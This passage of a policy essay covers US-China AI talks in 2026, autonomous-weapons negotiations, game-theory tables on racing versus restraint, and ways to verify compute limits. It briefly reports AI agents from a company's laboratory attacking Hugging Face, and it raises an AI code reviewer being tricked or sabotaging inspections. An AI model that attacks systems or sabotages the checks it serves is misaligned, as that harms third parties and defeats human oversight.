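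China had its own reason to talk. Anthropic had recently given a small group of users its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Beijing at first suspected the model was American hype, then began to worry that US companies would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee added that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably pursue tighter rules and faster deployment at the same time.

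In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, by the American commentators MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), recommended that technical experts discuss cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would avoid the worst quarrels but also exclude most of what developing countries want from the two powers.

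Before Xi came to Washington in late September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. White House documents call the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people.

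Trump and Xi also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year.

The incident channel could be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But the governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. Stephen Wu, an investor, raised both points in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

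Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day that new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. The next day Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In China's account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

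Human involvement could mean very different things. A commander might have to approve every strike, or might approve an operation once and let 200 drones choose their own targets all day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

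At the same gathering, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also told Fox News that both presidents want moderate safety rules and would work together on them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. These remarks suggest that he would reject a powerful international agency but might accept a deal with China.

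China's stated position sounds more open to cooperation. In September Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should not "guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The second phrase probably refers to chip controls, among other things. Neither Xi nor Trump has proposed a limit on training or on what models can do. The next round of the dialogue, led by Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

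### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a review conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

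Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a proposal that most members support.

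The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. If Washington does support human control of major operations, this conference was an obvious place to start putting that principle in writing. The reported US opposition suggests Washington does not want to be legally bound yet, though some governments argue that the existing laws of war are enough.

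### When racing pays

Both governments could want a slower race and still keep racing. Suppose each country either races or holds back, and mutual restraint scores 0 for both. If only one races, it gains 4 points and the other loses 4. Racing also creates dangers, such as loss of control, that hurt both countries no matter which one races.

Suppose both governments think the danger is small. If one country races, each country loses 1 point, and if both race, each loses 2. The American score comes first in each pair.

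| Danger seems small | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores −2 by racing and −5 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

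Now suppose both countries think the danger is great, so that it takes 6 points from each country if one races and 8 from each if both do.

| Danger seems great | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **US races** | −2, −10 | −8, −8 |

Winning the race is now worse than mutual restraint, because the winner is likely to be harmed by its own systems. The United States should therefore hold back if China does, but if China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing too than by facing the same danger from behind. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. With these scores, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

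The numbers are invented, but they show which beliefs matter. If one country holds back, racing stops being the other's best reply when its government thinks the harm from one country racing outweighs the value of the lead. In the tables, that harm rises from 1 to 6 while the lead stays at 4. Finke cites President Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that such strong beliefs led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have found expensive or intrusive.

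Both governments also have to believe that the danger is great. If Beijing thought so but Washington thought the danger small, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing's best reply would be to race as well. According to VOA, Trump has called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". That view seems closer to the table in which racing is always the better choice.

Verification makes each side more confident that the other is holding back. It also reduces what a side can gain by cheating, because the other can respond before it falls far behind. Suppose that inspections halve the value of a secret lead from 4 points to 2. If the danger is great, holding back is then never worse than racing, whatever the other side does. But if the danger seems small, a side that races while the other holds back still scores 1, against 0 if it holds back too. So better inspections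 won't produce an agreement between governments that aren't worried.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. It also makes him less willing to share anything. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", Trump said in September, according to CBS News. The lead may be shorter than he thinks, since Epoch AI puts the average US lead at seven months.

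The United States could in theory offer China chips in exchange for restraint, much as the conditional access plans would do with Indonesia. But China does not seem eager to buy them. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States now licenses for sale there, as it tries to build its own supply. Lee explained that Chinese security officials want American chips to serve only as a short-term stopgap.

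### Checking each other

The verification method closest to ready is a chip register like the one in Belfield's plan, which would start with reports from a few companies. China would have to let foreigners see the records of SMIC, which Scher lists among the few makers of cutting-edge chips. Chips already sold are harder to trace.

Even a good register could miss enough chips for a serious violation. If a country had 10 million H100s and its register missed 1 percent of them, the 100,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40 percent of their top speed. But if those chips were in one place, they would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellite images and electricity records would help find them.

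A country that hosts data centres would have to collect declarations from every operator, update them whenever chips moved and let outsiders check a sample of them. Malaysia is already planning part of this. The system would cost little compared with the data centres, but it would need officials who understand what they are counting.

Inspectors could visit data centres to check the register against the machines there. Scher gives two precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no member has ever demanded one. Counting chips needs no new technology, but inspections would still need an agreement, trained staff and rules to protect trade secrets.

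Inspection is more awkward for host countries than a register. A Chinese company might use American chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Malaysia would have to admit inspectors at short notice, perhaps from a rival of China, and override its operators' confidentiality agreements. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve each search. This would protect hosts from harassment by the United States or China, but it might give a cheat time to prepare.

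Checks on what the chips are doing are the most useful but the least ready. A register shows only where the chips are, so inspectors would also have to examine code, training data or the work passing through the chips. Scher describes an AI reviewer that would read a company's code and report only violations, so that human inspectors never saw the company's secrets. But the inspectors would need proof that the AI reviewer had seen everything, had not been tricked and was not sabotaging the checks. Another option is to build chips that run only approved models.

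A host would have to allow monitoring equipment inside its data centres, and might have to expose some patients' or taxpayers' records. Chips that run only approved models would be worse for a country seeking independence, because whoever approved the models could block the country's own. Registration and an occasional visit could be enough for small public centres, since they can't complete a frontier training run in any useful time.

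None of these methods finds a secret site on its own, so governments would also use satellites, spies and informants, as they do for weapons. Scher notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START barred members from interfering with each other's remote monitoring. Scher also proposes paying informants, as the US financial regulator does. Since 2010, it has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported violations. An engineer in Hangzhou would take a much greater risk by informing than a banker in New York, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

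Together, these methods could probably support a limit on the largest training runs within a year or two, if both governments wanted one. They could not reliably support a ban on AI research, because researchers can make progress with a few chips in an ordinary office.

Finke also mentions an arrangement in which each signatory holds a digital key that the others' AI data centres need to run, so any signatory could shut down the others' centres. But Finke assumes that governments won't have this system when they sign, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak guarantee between the United States and China, which already accuse each other of breaking promises.

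### What other states can do

Most countries have no vote in Washington or Beijing, but together they can make a slowdown easier or a race less profitable.

The most common tool is the collective statement. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the Geneva talks still produced no binding mandate. Countries can avoid the consensus rule there by negotiating through the General Assembly, an option the international campaign Stop Killer Robots has raised. States created the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons this way, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. An AI treaty without the leading powers would probably have the same weakness.

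A statement is more useful when it contains terms that negotiators could adopt. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose independent tests before release, a common safety baseline built from existing standards, and a trust fund so that poorer countries can attend the meetings. The European-led Call for Control also asks for testing. If Washington and Beijing start negotiating, countries that have already agreed on such terms will be better placed to get them included.

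Mineral export controls have changed American policy. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China answered with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved these measures in a truce. China also has a suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Few developing countries could copy this, because China dominates refining as well as mining, while a country that only mines ore can be replaced as a supplier and would lose income at once. China also used its minerals to get technology restrictions lifted, which speeds AI development up.

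Developing countries have many users but buy little of what US cloud companies sell abroad, which limits the bargaining power they get from controlling access to their markets. An American company could lose most of these customers and survive, though India, Brazil or Indonesia could still influence a company that is counting on future growth there. Threatening to withhold access would work best for a narrow demand that a company could meet cheaply, such as submitting a model to independent tests before selling it.

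Joint purchasing would make it easier to enforce a demand for published test results. A group of African governments could sign a single contract that rules out buying any model without them. That would make releases safer, but a company could still train and use a more dangerous model inside its own laboratory. The American agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside a company's laboratory.

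Sites and energy may be the most promising source of bargaining power, because companies want to build quickly and need land, water and large amounts of electricity. In return for a grid connection, a government can require a company to declare its chips, identify its large customers and admit inspectors. A country that did this alone might lose investment to its neighbour, but the five countries that need American licences for advanced chips have an interest in acting together. Strict common rules would strengthen their case for easier licences, and the records could later support an agreement between the United States and China.

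Host countries can't stop the race by checking foreign data centres, because American and Chinese companies could still train their largest models at home. But host countries can show that such checks work and give both powers evidence from places that neither controls. They could also write the rules protecting hospitals and universities before someone else does.

### Doubt and hope

Sceptics can point out that the agreements of 2026 require no sacrifice from either side. A government can attend a dialogue, answer a phone and promise that a human will be "involved" without delaying any model. Trump says that the United States will not slow down. Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, says that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China wants to end its dependence on American chips, and a cap agreed now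 might keep it in second place. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

An agreement may also become harder to reach. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets in January. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing can't tell which of Washington's quarrelling officials to deal with. On this view, poorer countries will be delayed for years if they build nothing until the great powers agree.

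Hopeful observers point out that in six months the two governments went from no official AI dialogue to a regular one led by senior officials. Each also has selfish reasons to continue, because neither wants to see terrorists obtain a model that can break into power grids or to mistake the other's runaway software for an attack. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, so the two countries need not trust each other first.

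The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can agree to limits. Washington and Moscow deeply distrusted each other, but they set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that August. However, they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and AI could change drastically in nine years. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue more modestly in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

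The United States and China are unlikely to accept limits on frontier AI in the next year, since neither president has asked for them. Narrower agreements are probably possible on reporting incidents, testing models before release and keeping the most dangerous ones from criminals. A serious accident could quickly change how both governments see the danger, and they would then need inspectors, registers and agreed definitions, which take years to prepare. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an AI incident and a named contact office in each government would be a small result, but it would show that the two governments can keep at least one of their promises about AI.
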